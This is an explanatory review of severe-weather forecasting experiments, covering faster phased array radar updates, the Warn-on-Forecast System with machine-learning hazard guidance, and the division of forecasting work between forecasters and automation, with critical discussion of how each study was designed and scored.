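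The researchers also counted the forecasters' observations, interpretations of them, and predictions in the timelines. The fast group made significantly more observations in both events (p = 0.045 and p = 0.041), but the groups did not differ significantly in interpretations or predictions. People who receive five times as many scans have more to notice, so the higher count is weak evidence that they understood the storm better. One forecaster in the fast group mentioned relatively few observations and still outperformed most of the others.

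People recalling their decisions may forget what they were thinking or tidy up their reasons, and some decisions are too automatic to describe. One forecaster in the slow group said of her thinking that it was "hard for me to put it into words". Forecasters who know they will have to explain themselves may also decide more carefully than usual. The researchers tried to reduce this effect by telling them that the experiment was not a test and that their answers would be anonymous.

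### 2015: three speeds for every forecaster

The fourth experiment had 30 forecasters from 25 offices and nine events. Three events had tornadoes, three had hail or damaging wind but no tornado, and three were "null" cases. Two of the null cases had no severe weather, and the other was a rotating storm that produced hail but no tornado. The researchers tested radar updates about every one and five minutes, and also every two minutes, which forecasters had suggested in 2013.

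The researchers randomly divided the forecasters into three groups of ten and rotated the update speeds between them. For three events of the same type, a rotation could look like this:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 min | 2 min | 5 min |
| Group 2 | 2 min | 5 min | 1 min |
| Group 3 | 5 min | 1 min | 2 min |

Each forecaster works on every event once and uses all three speeds across the events, so a very good forecaster contributes to the results for every speed, not just one. Ten forecasters work on each event at each speed, so an easy storm cannot favour one speed. Forecasters do not repeat a storm at different speeds because they would know how it ended after the first time.

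The forecasters again worked alone and watched a briefing video before each event. A practice case at the start of the week let them set up their screens, load the radar data and issue warnings before the events that counted. The practice was important because software trouble had spoiled one of the six results in 2010. The nine events came in random order.

Several of the storms produced more than one hazard, so the researchers needed a rule for warnings of the wrong type. One of the National Weather Service's two scoring methods counts any severe weather warning as correct if any severe hazard occurs. In 2010, one fast pair earned six minutes of lead time this way because they issued a severe thunderstorm warning before a tornado occurred. The other method compares each warning only with hazards of the same type, so hail inside a tornado warning counts neither for nor against the forecaster.

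Wilson and colleagues combined the two. Hail or wind inside a tornado warning counted as a hit and had a lead time, since the warning had alerted people to a dangerous storm, but the warning still counted as a false alarm if no tornado formed. A tornado inside a severe thunderstorm warning counted as a miss. For example, if a forecaster issues a tornado warning at 16:00, large hail falls at 16:12 and no tornado forms, the forecaster gets a hit on the hail, with a lead time of 12 minutes, and a tornado false alarm.

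### Results by speed and by event

Faster updates went with longer lead times and more tornadoes detected:

| Updates | Median lead time, all warnings | Tornado POD | Tornado FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 17 min | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 2 min | 14.5 min | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 5 min | 13.6 min | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The difference in lead times was not statistically significant (p = 0.1683). Compared with five-minute updates, one-minute updates reduced tornado false alarms, but two-minute updates did not. For severe thunderstorm warnings, the false alarm ratio was 0.36 or 0.37 at every update speed.

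The benefit varied greatly between storms. The table gives median lead times in minutes for the first severe report of the relevant type.

| Event | 1 min | 2 min | 5 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging wind | 19.5 | 18 | 10.5 |
| Hail and wind | 10 | 11 | 6.5 |
| Tornado in a cluster of rotating storms | 7.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| First of several tornadoes from one rotating storm | 14.5 | 9 | 11 |
| Tornado in a line of storms | 0 | 0 | 0 |

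The benefit of faster updates was clearest in the cluster of storms, where eight of the ten forecasters with one-minute updates caught the tornado, compared with six at two minutes and one at five minutes. In the line of storms, only five of the 30 forecasters issued a tornado warning before the tornado, and most of the others who warned did so after hearing a report of it. Faster data could not help much if forecasters were reluctant to warn for that kind of storm. An event with hail alone left little room for improvement, because every forecaster caught the hail, mostly with a lead time near 24 minutes, and none had a false alarm.

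Fast updates also seemed to help forecasters avoid unnecessary tornado warnings. In the null case with a rotating storm, one of the ten forecasters with one-minute updates issued a tornado warning, compared with four with two-minute updates and five with five-minute updates. But in one of the quiet null cases, 26 of the 30 forecasters issued a severe thunderstorm warning, and update speed made almost no difference.

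Some of these numbers depend heavily on how the researchers counted missed tornadoes. *2015 Phased Array Radar Innovative Sensing Experiment*, an early analysis by Heinselman, Bowden and colleagues, gave median tornado lead times of 14.5, 13 and 11.5 minutes for the cluster of storms, while the final paper gives 7.5, 3.5 and 0. The early analysis included only successful warnings, while the final one evidently counted misses as zero. The papers also list different times for the tornado, which may account for part of the gap. Leaving out the misses hides most of the benefit of fast updates in this event, since the main problem with slow updates was that nine of the ten forecasters using them missed the tornado.

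### What the pooled result means

The p-value of 0.1683 is too high to rule out chance, but the data are also compatible with faster updates giving a real gain of several minutes, which could matter to someone who needs to reach shelter. The advantage, averaged over this mix of events, was not large or consistent enough for this test to detect reliably.

The statistical test probably made a real difference harder to find. Wilson and colleagues used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the lead times together and checks whether those from one speed tend to be higher. It treats the three sets of lead times as if they came from unrelated people and ignores which storm each one belongs to, so the difference between a storm that everyone caught 24 minutes ahead and one that almost everyone missed counts as noise. Comparing forecasters within each storm, and allowing for each person's general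 tendency to warn early or late, would have made better use of the rotation. More events would also have helped.

The researchers did find a significant difference when they kept only the first report from each event and dropped the hail-only event and the line of storms, where speed had mattered little. The medians were then 14.5, 10.5 and 5.5 minutes (p = 0.0013). Looking at first reports is reasonable because the first warning of the day tends to be the hardest. Removing events because they showed little benefit is a mistake, though, since it will make almost any tool look better. The smaller analysis can suggest which storms a new trial should include, but its p-value is weak evidence of a benefit.

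Faster updates probably help with some storms. Lead times tended to be longer with faster updates in the 2010, 2013 and 2015 experiments, and the interviews suggest a plausible reason. The average benefit over a normal season is much less certain, because it depends on how often each kind of storm occurs, and the researchers chose their nine events for variety.

### Workload

The 2015 experiment also tested whether faster data would overload forecasters. In 2013 one of them had compared one-minute updates to a "firehose" with no off switch, though he became more comfortable with practice. While the 2015 forecasters watched their recordings, they rated their mental effort for every five minutes of the event on a five-level scale:

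1. Underutilised: nothing to do.
2. Relaxed: more than enough time.
3. Comfortable: busy, with everything under control.
4. High: working at the limit and putting off less important tasks.
5. Excessive: overloaded, with some tasks left undone.

The median rating was 2 or 3 for every group in every event. Ratings differed significantly between update speeds in seven of the nine events, and forecasters with one-minute updates gave about twice as many ratings of 4 or 5 as those at either of the slower speeds. Only 26 ratings reached level 5, and 16 of those came from forecasters with one-minute updates. Some level 5 ratings had causes unrelated to the radar. Software trouble caused most of those from forecasters with slower updates, and one forecaster gave three because he or she needed the toilet.

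Median ratings can hide short periods of overload. A forecaster who is comfortable for half an hour but overloaded for five minutes may miss a tornado in that time. In the event with the fastest updates, where full-speed scans arrived every 32 to 40 seconds, some forecasters struggled to examine the data before more came in, and the group with two-minute updates did slightly better overall. The forecasters also worked alone and gave their ratings from memory. In a real office, colleagues could share the load, but there would also be more data to examine and more interruptions.

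### The Caney warning

On 28 April 2026, forecasters in Norman used phased array data to make operational warning decisions for the first time. Price (2026), in *Forecasters rely on phased array radar for tornado warning*, reports that the area's usual dish radar had developed technical problems earlier that day. The forecasters turned to a newer experimental radar in Norman, which they had been using as a supplement that spring. A tornado then hit Caney, Oklahoma. The National Weather Service (2026) lists it as an EF2 with a 21-mile (34 km) path and no deaths or injuries.

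The National Weather Service (2026) issued a tornado warning at about 3:01 p.m. that named Caney among the places at risk. The tornado began at 3:37, which would make the lead time 36 minutes. However, the only basis listed in the warning is rotation on radar, so it is unclear whether this was the decision that depended on the phased array data.

Kristofer Tuftedal, a research scientist who works on the radar, told Price that its data were a big part of why forecasters warned earlier than they would have with the dish radar. He may be right, but no other forecasters worked on the same storm with only the usual data, so nobody can measure the difference. Because the dish radar had problems, part of the benefit may also have come from having a second working radar, whatever its speed. The newer radar can also help forecasters tell rain from hail and flying debris, which the radar in the earlier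 experiments could not do.

The event also became news because a tornado struck and the warning succeeded. Price's article comes from the University of Oklahoma, which helps develop the radar, and would have been much less likely to appear if the warning had been a false alarm. Unlike the replays, Caney does provide evidence that the data can reach a working office in time and that forecasters will act on them when the danger is real. Mark Fox, who heads the Norman office, said that the data also helped with several decisions not to warn. Testing whether the radar improves warnings in service would require a record of every decision to warn or not to warn over at least a season, including false alarms and missed tornadoes.

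## Forecasting storms with and without machine-learning guidance

A live test can include a comparison group by having two groups forecast the same storms at the same time, as the Spring Forecasting Experiment did in 2021 and 2022. In 2021, one group drew outlooks with the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS) and the other without it. In 2022, both groups had WoFS, and one also had a machine-learning system that turned WoFS output into probabilities of tornadoes, hail and damaging wind. Both groups faced the same weather, so it is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

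Participants drew a separate outlook for each hazard and each hour, looking at most a few hours ahead. US forecasters do not normally issue hourly outlooks like these, so the task was new even to the professionals.

### Outlooks with and without WoFS in 2021

The 2021 experiment ran online because of the pandemic, on weekdays from 3 May to 4 June. *WoFS and the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Gallo, Clark and colleagues, 2024) describes two rounds of forecasting each afternoon. Between 2:15 and 3:15, participants drew outlooks for 5:00–6:00 and 6:00–7:00. Between 3:15 and 4:00, they updated these and added one for 7:00–8:00. The organisers left at least an hour between the end of each round and the first forecast period so that participants could not wait for the latest radar scan and project the storms' movement forward.

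Each group included two National Weather Service forecasters, called the experts, and the organisers scored each expert's outlooks separately. The other members were mostly researchers, academics and model developers, and the organisers averaged their outlooks into one "consensus" outlook per group. Both groups had radar, a routine storm model that updated every hour and several experimental models. Only one group also had WoFS, so the experiment measured the benefit of adding WoFS to an already large supply of guidance.

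The organisers scored the final outlooks from 23 days against storm reports. Participants rated the outlooks from 18 of those days the next morning, and the organisers converted their ratings, from "poor" to "excellent", into scores from 1 to 5. Each day had 90 outlooks, and anyone who rated the final round had 54 maps to sort.

Two of the objective scores need some explanation. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well a forecast separates dangerous places from quiet ones. If someone picks one point that had the hazard nearby and one that did not, the AUC is the chance that the forecast gave the first point the higher probability, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The fractions skill score measures how closely the forecast map matches the map of what happened:

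fractions skill score = 1 − Σ(p − o)² / (Σp² + Σo²)

Here p is the forecast probability at each point, and o is 1 if there was a report within 39 km and 0 otherwise. A perfect match scores 1. A forecast that puts high probabilities in slightly the wrong place can do badly on this score but still have a good AUC.

| Measure | Experts with WoFS, compared with experts without it | Consensus with WoFS, compared with consensus without it |
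|---|---|---|
| Next-day ratings, final round | Higher for all three hazards (p < 0.05) | No significant difference |
| Fractions skill score | Higher for most hazards and hours | Higher for hail, lower for tornadoes and wind |
| Reliability | Similar, with hail and wind probabilities too high in both groups | Similar |

The experts with WoFS also had the highest AUC for tornadoes in all three hours, and for hail and wind in the first hour. Most of the gain in AUC came from the outer, low-probability contours, which enclosed more of the reports but sometimes also more area without any. The tornado results at higher probability thresholds, such as 10% and 15%, are more impressive because the experts with WoFS had both a higher POD and a lower false alarm ratio, which they could not have achieved by drawing larger areas alone. However, the three forecast hours had only 36 tornado reports over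 the whole experiment, compared with 294 of hail and 148 of wind.

WoFS seems to have made the experts' forecasts more specific. Experts with WoFS drew more contours on average than those without it, and often marked several separate danger areas. On 3 May they identified a northern cluster of storms that the other experts missed. The local office issued severe thunderstorm warnings for those storms, but raters had no reports of damage from them. A rater who looked at the warnings could therefore give credit for a forecast that a score based on reports would count as a false alarm. On 27 May the extra detail was less helpful. One expert with WoFS drew a broad area of high hail probabilities and the other drew several separate areas, but neither forecast was clearly better than the single, compact areas drawn by the experts without WoFS.

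The ratings may also have favoured WoFS for reasons unrelated to forecast quality. The rating page put each group's outlooks on a separate row, and Gallo and colleagues do not mention hiding which group each row belonged to. Participants had just spent an afternoon with WoFS and might have expected its outlooks to be better. *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2021* (Clark, Jirak and colleagues, 2021) reports that 81% of their survey responses called WoFS at least moderately useful. The objective scores do not have this problem, and they mostly favour WoFS too.

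### The "practically perfect" reference

Raters also used a "practically perfect" forecast, a map that shows roughly what a forecaster might have drawn with advance knowledge of the storm reports. The organisers mark the area around each report and blur the result with a Gaussian smoother, so that the probability fades with distance and is higher where reports overlap. The map helps raters judge how high a probability was reasonable and how large an area a good forecast might have covered.

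The result depends heavily on the width of the smoother, usually written σ. In 2021 the organisers used 40 km for hourly outlooks. They had been using 120 km for 24-hour outlooks and 80 km for four-hour ones, and halved the latter. With a 40 km smoother, a single isolated report produced a peak probability of about 34%. A simple formula shows how quickly the peak falls as the width increases. If every point within 39 km of the report counts as a hit before smoothing, the peak is:

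peak = 1 − exp(−39² / 2σ²)

This gives about 38% for a width of 40 km, close to the organisers' figure, and about 14% for 70 km. A 5% forecast for the same tornado therefore looks far too low on the 40 km map but only a little low on the 70 km map. The experts' tornado probabilities were mostly 5% or less, which can be appropriate for such a rare hazard because a forecaster does not know in advance which of many similar storms will produce the tornado.

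Participants often complained that the reference areas were too small and precise for any forecaster to match. The organisers told them to give more weight to the reports than to the reference contours. Because one report produced a reference value of about 34%, the organisers also asked participants to draw at least a 30% contour wherever they felt fairly confident that reports would occur. This instruction may have contributed to the excessive hail and wind probabilities.

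After the experiment, Gallo and colleagues looked for a better smoothing width by comparing the experts' outlooks with reference maps smoothed by 10 to 120 km. They treated the outlooks as the truth and chose the reference maps that matched them best. The best-matching maps had the most smoothing for tornadoes and the least for wind, and they recommended 70 km based on the average.

This procedure finds a reference that looks like what forecasters draw, so the reference is useful as a visual aid but is a poor independent standard. If forecasters habitually draw areas that are too large, the reference will be too large. The best match was also usually 10 to 20 km narrower for experts with WoFS than for those without it, so a narrower reference makes the WoFS outlooks look relatively better. The 40 km reference could therefore have slightly exaggerated the advantage of WoFS in the 2021 ratings,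 but it did not affect the objective scores, which used the reports directly.

### From storm tracks to probabilities

WoFS predicts winds, rain and rotating updraughts, but its raw output does not include a calibrated probability that a storm will produce large hail or a tornado. A forecaster has to infer that probability from dozens of maps. WoFS-ML-Severe, the machine-learning system tested in 2022, is designed to estimate it automatically. *Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards* (Flora, Potvin and colleagues, 2020) explains the method.

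The system first finds strong updraughts in each of the 18 WoFS forecasts by marking every point where the air rises at 10 metres per second or more at some time in a 30-minute period. It then discards patches smaller than 108 square kilometres. Each remaining patch is the track of one predicted storm. For each point, the system then calculates the percentage of the 18 forecasts that have a storm there.

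Next, an algorithm divides this combined map into regions, each meant to cover the places where one storm might go. It grows each region outwards from a local peak until the region reaches a size limit or a neighbouring region. A region may be large because the storm is large or because the 18 forecasts disagree about where it will be.

The system describes each region with 113 numbers. Of these, 76 are averages across the region, such as the mean wind shear and how much the 18 forecasts differ on it. Another 30 describe the storm's peak strength. To calculate these, the system finds a near-maximum value in each forecast, then takes the mean and spread of the 18 values. If it averaged the forecasts first, storms in slightly different places would blur together and their peaks would disappear. The last seven numbers describe the region's size, shape and orientation.

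A statistical model then turns the 113 numbers into a probability for each hazard. The simplest version, logistic regression, multiplies each number x by a learned weight β, adds them up and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₁₃x₁₁₃

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The developers fitted the weights using 81 days of WoFS forecasts from the springs of 2017 to 2019 and records of whether the hazard was reported in each region. They also trained random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees. On these past forecasts, the machine-learning models gave more reliable probabilities than a simpler method based only on how strongly the predicted updraughts rotated.

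The resulting probability applies to a storm, whereas an outlook gives probabilities for places. A 40% chance of hail from a storm means that hail is 40% likely somewhere in the region, so the chance within 25 miles of a particular town may be lower. Participants in 2022 had to convert storm probabilities into outlook probabilities themselves. The system also cannot correct WoFS when WoFS predicts no storm, because there is then no region to assess. In 2021, participants judged an earlier version without using it to forecast. They said it identified the main hazard well but was of little use when WoFS had put the storms in the wrong place.

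### The explanation display

In 2022, participants could click on a storm region to see more about its hazard probability. A display showed five of the most influential predictors for that hazard and where the storm's values lay among those of past storms that had produced reports. For instance, a forecaster could see that a storm's predicted rotation was strong even compared with earlier tornado-producing storms.

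The display gives context for a probability more than it explains how the model produced it. The developers chose the five predictors in advance, using several ranking methods and their own judgement. They showed the same five for every storm and for both logistic regression and the random forest, even though the two models could give different probabilities. If an unusual storm had a high probability because of a sixth predictor, the display would not show that predictor's influence. When the organisers later asked participants what they would prefer, the most common choice was predictors specific to each storm.

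Most participants rated the display at least somewhat useful, though slightly less so than the probabilities. Some said it helped them understand the model's inputs. Others barely opened it, didn't know how it should change their outlook, or found it added to what was already too much information.

### The 2022 experiment

The 2022 experiment was also online and ran from 2 May to 3 June. *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports that each group had two National Weather Service forecasters and four to six other participants. The control group had the full set of WoFS products, and the treated group also had the machine-learning products. Both groups could consult any other weather information online.

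The organisers randomly assigned people to forecast with or without the new guidance. People also changed groups during the week, so someone might be in the control group from Monday to Wednesday and in the treated group on Thursday and Friday. An unusually good forecaster could therefore contribute to both sides of the comparison, as with the rotation of radar speeds in 2015.

Flora and colleagues report 260 participants, but *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2022* (Clark, Jirak and colleagues, 2022) reports just over 165 participants and 260 survey responses, so 260 is probably the number of responses. Either way, only four experts drew outlooks on a given day.

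Participants again worked in two rounds. Between 2:15 and 3:15 they drew outlooks for 4:00–5:00 and 5:00–6:00, and then they updated both. The timing was less demanding than in 2021, because the first forecast hour began at about the time participants finished their updates. By then both groups could often see the storms on radar, which probably left less for the guidance to add. Later forecast hours, which this experiment did not include, would give the best evidence of the guidance's value several hours ahead.

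### Results for each hazard

The treated experts did better than the control experts on all the main objective scores. Besides AUC, Flora and colleagues used a score that ignores correct forecasts of quiet weather, which are easy to accumulate when most of the map is quiet. They plotted POD against the success ratio (1 minus the false alarm ratio) at each probability threshold and measured the area under the curve. This area is listed in the table as the detection score.

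| Hazard | AUC, treated experts | Gain in detection score over control experts | Most common rating of the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 0.83 | More than 50% | Somewhat useful |
| Hail | 0.91 | 20–25% | Very useful |
| Wind | 0.90 | 20–25% | Very useful |

The large percentage improvement for tornadoes is misleading, because every group scored much lower on tornadoes than on the other hazards, so even a small absolute improvement can be a large percentage. Over the whole experiment, the two forecast hours also included only 70 tornado reports, compared with 815 wind reports. Flora and colleagues conclude that the guidance helped most with wind and least with tornadoes.

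The treated experts' outlooks were also the most reliable for all three hazards and had the best Brier skill scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. A 30% forecast contributes (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the hazard occurs and 0.3² = 0.09 if it doesn't. The skill score compares this average with that of a forecaster who always gives the hazard's overall frequency:

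Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the forecasts / Brier score of the constant forecast)

Any score above zero beats the constant forecast. The reliable probabilities are good evidence that the experts converted storm probabilities into map probabilities correctly, since they could easily have made the mistake of copying the numbers across.

Participants also rated the treated experts' outlooks significantly higher for all three hazards (p < 0.05), with the largest difference for wind. *The Third Real-Time, Virtual Spring Forecasting Experiment to Advance Severe Weather Prediction* (Clark, Jirak and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the first time machine-learning guidance had improved human forecasts based on WoFS.

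The p-values probably overstate the strength of the evidence. Several people rated each map, and each day's 72 maps covered the same few hours of weather, yet the test treated every rating as independent. The survey covered only 21 days. A better test would calculate one difference per day between the groups and check whether those differences were consistently positive. Flora and colleagues give no significance tests for the objective scores.

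The maps from individual days suggest how the guidance helped. On 3 May the raw WoFS output had only a weak wind signal in north-west Ohio, but the machine-learning guidance highlighted the area. The treated experts included it in their outlooks, and damaging wind followed. The control experts badly underestimated the event, and the treated experts' total danger area for wind was nearly ten times as large as theirs. On 26 May the control experts' area was six times as large as the treated experts', and one treated expert's small area matched the reports well. So the guidance did not consistently make people draw larger or smaller areas. When the treated experts did poorly, the control experts did poorly too, which suggests that the guidance rarely spoiled an otherwise good forecast.

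The wind result may partly reflect the quality of the reports. A gust below the official threshold for severe wind can knock down a tree, and someone may still report the gust as severe. The model learned from these kinds of reports, and the experiment scored outlooks against them. Flora and colleagues point out that the guidance may have improved people's predictions of where reports would appear more than their predictions of severe gusts. Measured wind speeds would be a better check where instruments are dense enough.

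### Confidence and products viewed

Participants rated their confidence after drawing their outlooks and before they knew the outcome. The treated group answered "very" or "extremely" confident more often for tornadoes and hail, but the groups did not differ significantly for any hazard. Both groups typically answered "moderately." Yet most people in the treated group said the guidance had increased their confidence. They may have been describing times when it agreed with their own view, since many also said that disagreement made them less confident. Without a control group, their comments alone would have suggested a larger effect.

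Better forecasts with no significant rise in confidence could be a good outcome, because an AI system that made people more certain but no more accurate would be dangerous. But these averages don't show whether participants were more confident on days they were right.

The treated group reported viewing more products than the control group (p < 0.05), although the developers had expected the guidance to save effort by summarising many WoFS maps in one. The most common answer was 11 to 15 products in the treated group and 6 to 10 in the control group. One likely reason is that treated participants wanted to check the new probabilities against familiar maps, especially when the guidance highlighted an unexpected place. The machine-learning maps may also account for some of the increase, because they were extra WoFS products that only the treated group was supposed to open.

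These counts come from people's memory, not from logs of what they opened, and they are a poor measure of effort because a glance at one map counts the same as ten minutes with another. If the guidance prompted people to examine the weather more thoroughly, part of the improvement may have come from this extra viewing. That would still be a benefit of having the guidance, but it might disappear in a busy office where forecasters had no time for the extra checks.

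### Contamination between groups

Contamination occurs when people in a control group receive some of the treatment. It was a risk in 2022 because both groups used the same website, and the organisers had no time to build a way to hide the machine-learning pages from the control group. Instead, they trusted control participants to follow a rule against opening those pages. The groups met in separate video calls, and facilitators often repeated the rule.

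If some people broke it, the experiment would tend to underestimate the benefit. Suppose that the guidance improves a forecaster's score by 10 points and that a quarter of the control group secretly uses it with the same benefit. The control group's average rises by 2.5 points, so the measured difference is only 7.5. In general:

measured uplift = true uplift × (1 − share of the control group using the guidance)

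Changing groups during the week could have a similar effect. A forecaster who spent two days with the guidance might learn that WoFS tends to understate a certain kind of wind threat, then use that knowledge after moving to the control group. Flora and colleagues argue that a few days was too short to learn much. This is probably true of most participants, but they could have checked by comparing control forecasts by forecasters who had already used the guidance with those by forecasters who had not.

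Other differences between the groups could have exaggerated the benefit. Facilitators began every session of the treated group with an overview of both WoFS and the new products, so its members may have had more instruction in WoFS itself. The control group knew it was not getting the new products, and the repeated reminders may have made its task seem less interesting. Even if some control participants cheated, which would have reduced the measured benefit, the true benefit could still be smaller than the measured one.

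The 2021 design kept the groups' tools further apart, but the WoFS group drew its contours directly over WoFS maps while the other group used a separate drawing tool. Some of the difference between the groups could have come from the convenience of drawing over the guidance. It would be better to give both groups the same website and drawing tool, and to use each person's login to control which products they can open.

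Random assignment also does not make the participants typical. Forecasters applied to take part, and regional managers chose among them, so most were probably keen on new tools. Enthusiasts may put more effort into learning a system and get more from it than their colleagues. They may also trust it too readily, which could make their forecasts worse when it is wrong. Participants could also concentrate on one forecasting task, without the phone calls and other duties of a normal shift.

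### Experts against the consensus

Both experiments also compared the experts with the consensus of the other participants. In 2021 the experts usually had better AUCs, but the consensus outlooks were more reliable. Averaging explains much of this difference. If one person forecasts a 30% chance for a place and four others forecast 5%, the consensus is 10%, so one person's overconfidence has much less effect. Averaging also blurs a small danger area that only one or two people correctly identified.

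The main benefit of WoFS was detail about the location of storms, and averaging several people's slightly different maps loses some of that detail. This may be why WoFS improved the ratings of the experts' outlooks but not those of the consensus. WoFS may also have led the less experienced participants to be precise in the wrong places, which would explain why their consensus had lower fractions skill scores for tornadoes and wind.

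The comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise, because the experts' outlooks came from individuals and the non-experts' came from a group. The organisers could have separated the effect of expertise from the effect of combining forecasts by also scoring each non-expert individually and averaging the outlooks of the two experts in each group.

In 2022 the consensus with machine-learning guidance did about as well as the experts without it, or better, on all three hazards. This is striking because the participants had at most two or three days with the guidance, though many were researchers who knew a lot about storms. Averaging may have helped them. The guidance may also have been good enough that following it closely produced a good outlook, in which case a forecast made directly from it might have done just as well.

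### The missing score for the guidance alone

Gallo and colleagues compared people with and without WoFS, and Flora and colleagues compared people with and without the machine-learning guidance. Neither paper reports a score for the guidance alone for the same hours and places as the outlooks. The experiments therefore estimate uplift but cannot show whether the forecasters improved on the guidance or made it worse.

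Earlier and later tests of the guidance don't fill the gap. The 2020 study scored the machine-learning models alone, but on past forecasts and by storm region instead of by place. *Evaluation of the Warn-on-Forecast Machine Learning System* (Flora, Potvin and colleagues, 2023), a conference summary, reports that the models also outperformed simpler automatic methods in real time. That result doesn't show that the models outperform forecasters, with or without the guidance.

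A smaller experiment in 2019 came closer. *Exploring the Watch-to-Warning Space* (2022) reports hourly outlooks that two National Weather Service forecasters drew with WoFS on 13 days, and scores WoFS's own probabilities of rotating updraughts. Both the forecasters and the guidance had skill, and on some days the forecasters consistently improved on the guidance by correcting its errors. This is some evidence that people can improve on WoFS, but rotation is only a rough proxy for hail, wind and tornadoes. A model trained to predict those hazards would be harder to improve on.

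The 2022 outlooks are public, so researchers could still make the missing comparison between them and the machine-learning output if the output from those days survives. They would need a rule for turning storm probabilities into probabilities within 25 miles of each point, and they should set it using earlier years so that it is not fitted to the 2022 reports. They could then score the resulting maps on the same days, hours and reports as the experts' outlooks. To keep the comparison fair, they should use only the WoFS runs that reached participants before they finished drawing their outlooks, because the first output took roughly 25 minutes to arrive.

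## Dividing the work between forecaster and automation: the hazard information experiments

In the 2022 experiment, forecasters consulted machine-learning probabilities and then drew their own outlooks. In another series of experiments in Norman, which began in 2014, an algorithm drafted the forecast and the forecaster decided how much of the draft to keep. The researchers wanted to know which parts of the job forecasters would hand over and whether they could keep up with the rest.

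### Storm objects in place of fixed warning areas

A forecaster can trim the area of a US tornado or severe thunderstorm warning as the storm moves away but cannot extend it, so a long-lived storm needs a series of warnings. The forecaster must also choose between issuing a warning and not issuing one. If a forecaster thinks a storm has a 30% chance of producing large hail and decides not to warn, the public doesn't learn about that chance.

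Probabilistic Hazard Information (PHI) replaces the fixed area with an "object", an outline that moves with the storm. Each object has a speed, a direction, a duration and a probability trend, which is a curve showing how likely the hazard is at each moment in that duration. The forecaster can also attach a few sentences of explanation, called the discussion. The software uses the object to project a plume ahead of the storm, with probabilities that fade towards the edges. A person in the storm's path can select a location and see when the storm should arrive and leave.

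For hail and damaging wind, the drafts came from ProbSevere, a statistical model that combines satellite, radar and weather-model data. About every two minutes it outlines the storms on radar, including those too weak for a warning, and estimates each one's chance of producing severe weather in the next hour. *Forecaster Decision-Making with Automated Probabilistic Guidance* (Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues, 2016) reports that forecasters in 2015 could hide all storm objects above or below a chosen probability, allow or reject a single object, or override some of its attributes.

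### Four levels of automation

After the 2015 tests, the researchers sorted the ways of working into four levels, which Karstens, Correia and colleagues (2018), in *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events*, define mainly by who controls the outline:

| Level | Outline and position | Motion, probability trend and discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecaster | Forecaster |
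| 2 | Forecaster | Automation, except where the forecaster overrides it |
| 3 | Automation | Automation, except where the forecaster overrides it |
| 4 | Automation | Automation |

A hypothetical storm forms at 4:00 p.m. ProbSevere outlines it, gives it a 20% chance of severe weather and updates the outline every two minutes. The forecaster is busy elsewhere and leaves it alone (level 4). At 4:20 radar shows signs of large hail. The outline still fits, so the forecaster lets the software keep moving it, but raises the probability to 70%, writes a discussion and upgrades the object to a warning (level 3). At 4:40 a weaker storm moves alongside, and the automated outline expands to cover both. The forecaster redraws it around the dangerous storm and keeps the automated speed and direction (level 2). At 5:00 the storm begins to rotate strongly. The forecaster draws a small ellipse around the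 rotation and sets every attribute of a new tornado object by hand (level 1).

Forecasters in the experiments tended to follow this pattern, leaving weak storms to the software and taking full manual control of the most dangerous ones. They therefore needed to move between levels as a storm grew or decayed. This was difficult before 2017, because a forecaster who had taken over part of an object had to maintain it until it expired. The 2017 version of the tool let forecasters hand control back.

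The software also had trouble tracking storms that merged or split. It may lose an object, replace it with a new one or absorb it into a neighbour. In 2015 forecasters often responded by taking manual control, which added to their work. In 2016 some returned to a storm and found that their object had been absorbed into another and the history of what they had written was gone. During that experiment the researchers changed the tool so that it kept the forecaster's object on the screen and showed the proposed merger or split in blue. The forecaster could accept the proposal and carry the history over, or block it. This worked well when failures were rare, but some groups of storms merged and split so often that the repairs became a separate task.

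### How often forecasters used each level

Software logs recorded every forecast that a person issued, so they cover levels 1 to 3 but not level 4, where nobody acts. In 2015 forecasters made about 60% of these forecasts manually and split the rest between levels 2 and 3. In 2016 more than 80% were at level 3. In 2017 the split was slightly more balanced, but forecasters still favoured level 3.

Karstens and colleagues attribute the jump from 2015 to 2016 mainly to changes in the tool. The ProbSevere algorithm had changed little, so the jump is weak evidence that forecasters had come to trust it more. The mix of hazards probably mattered too. In 2015, the tornado algorithm produced so many objects that forecasters deleted them and started again. From 2016 they made all tornado objects by hand, and this count apparently excludes them.

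Some of the level 3 forecasts in 2016 may not have been what the forecaster intended. When an outline was under automatic control, the tool still displayed the controls for reshaping it but discarded any changes when the forecaster pressed "issue". The log would then record a forecaster who had tried to correct the shape as having accepted it.

The logs also recorded which attributes forecasters changed. At levels 2 and 3, they overrode the discussion and the probability trend more than 80% of the time, speed and direction 40–50% of the time, and the outline only 10–20% of the time. They kept ProbSevere's starting probability in about 5% of forecasts in 2016 and 30% in 2017. The share probably rose because the 2017 tool used machine learning to predict how each storm's probability would change, while the earlier tool drew a straight line down to zero.

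An override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were wise, but researchers could use the same records to calculate formal measures of reliance if they scored each change. Harrison, Karstens and McGovern (2017) report in *Verification and Analysis of Probabilistic Hazards Information Guidance* that forecasters in the first three experiments had trouble understanding the basis of the automated forecasts. This often led them to change the forecasts frequently, and some of the changes made the forecasts worse.

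### Scores for automated and human-made forecasts

The 2014 experiment included a small controlled test with six forecasters. The schedule in *Findings from the 2014 Hazardous Weather Testbed Probabilistic Hazard Information Experiment* (Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues, 2014) lists a control case with the usual warning software and, later, a test case with the PHI tool. *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Forecasting Methodology for Severe Convective Weather*, the main paper on the experiment, reports that over two hail events the probabilistic forecasts were more skilful than ordinary warnings and were reliable at low probabilities.

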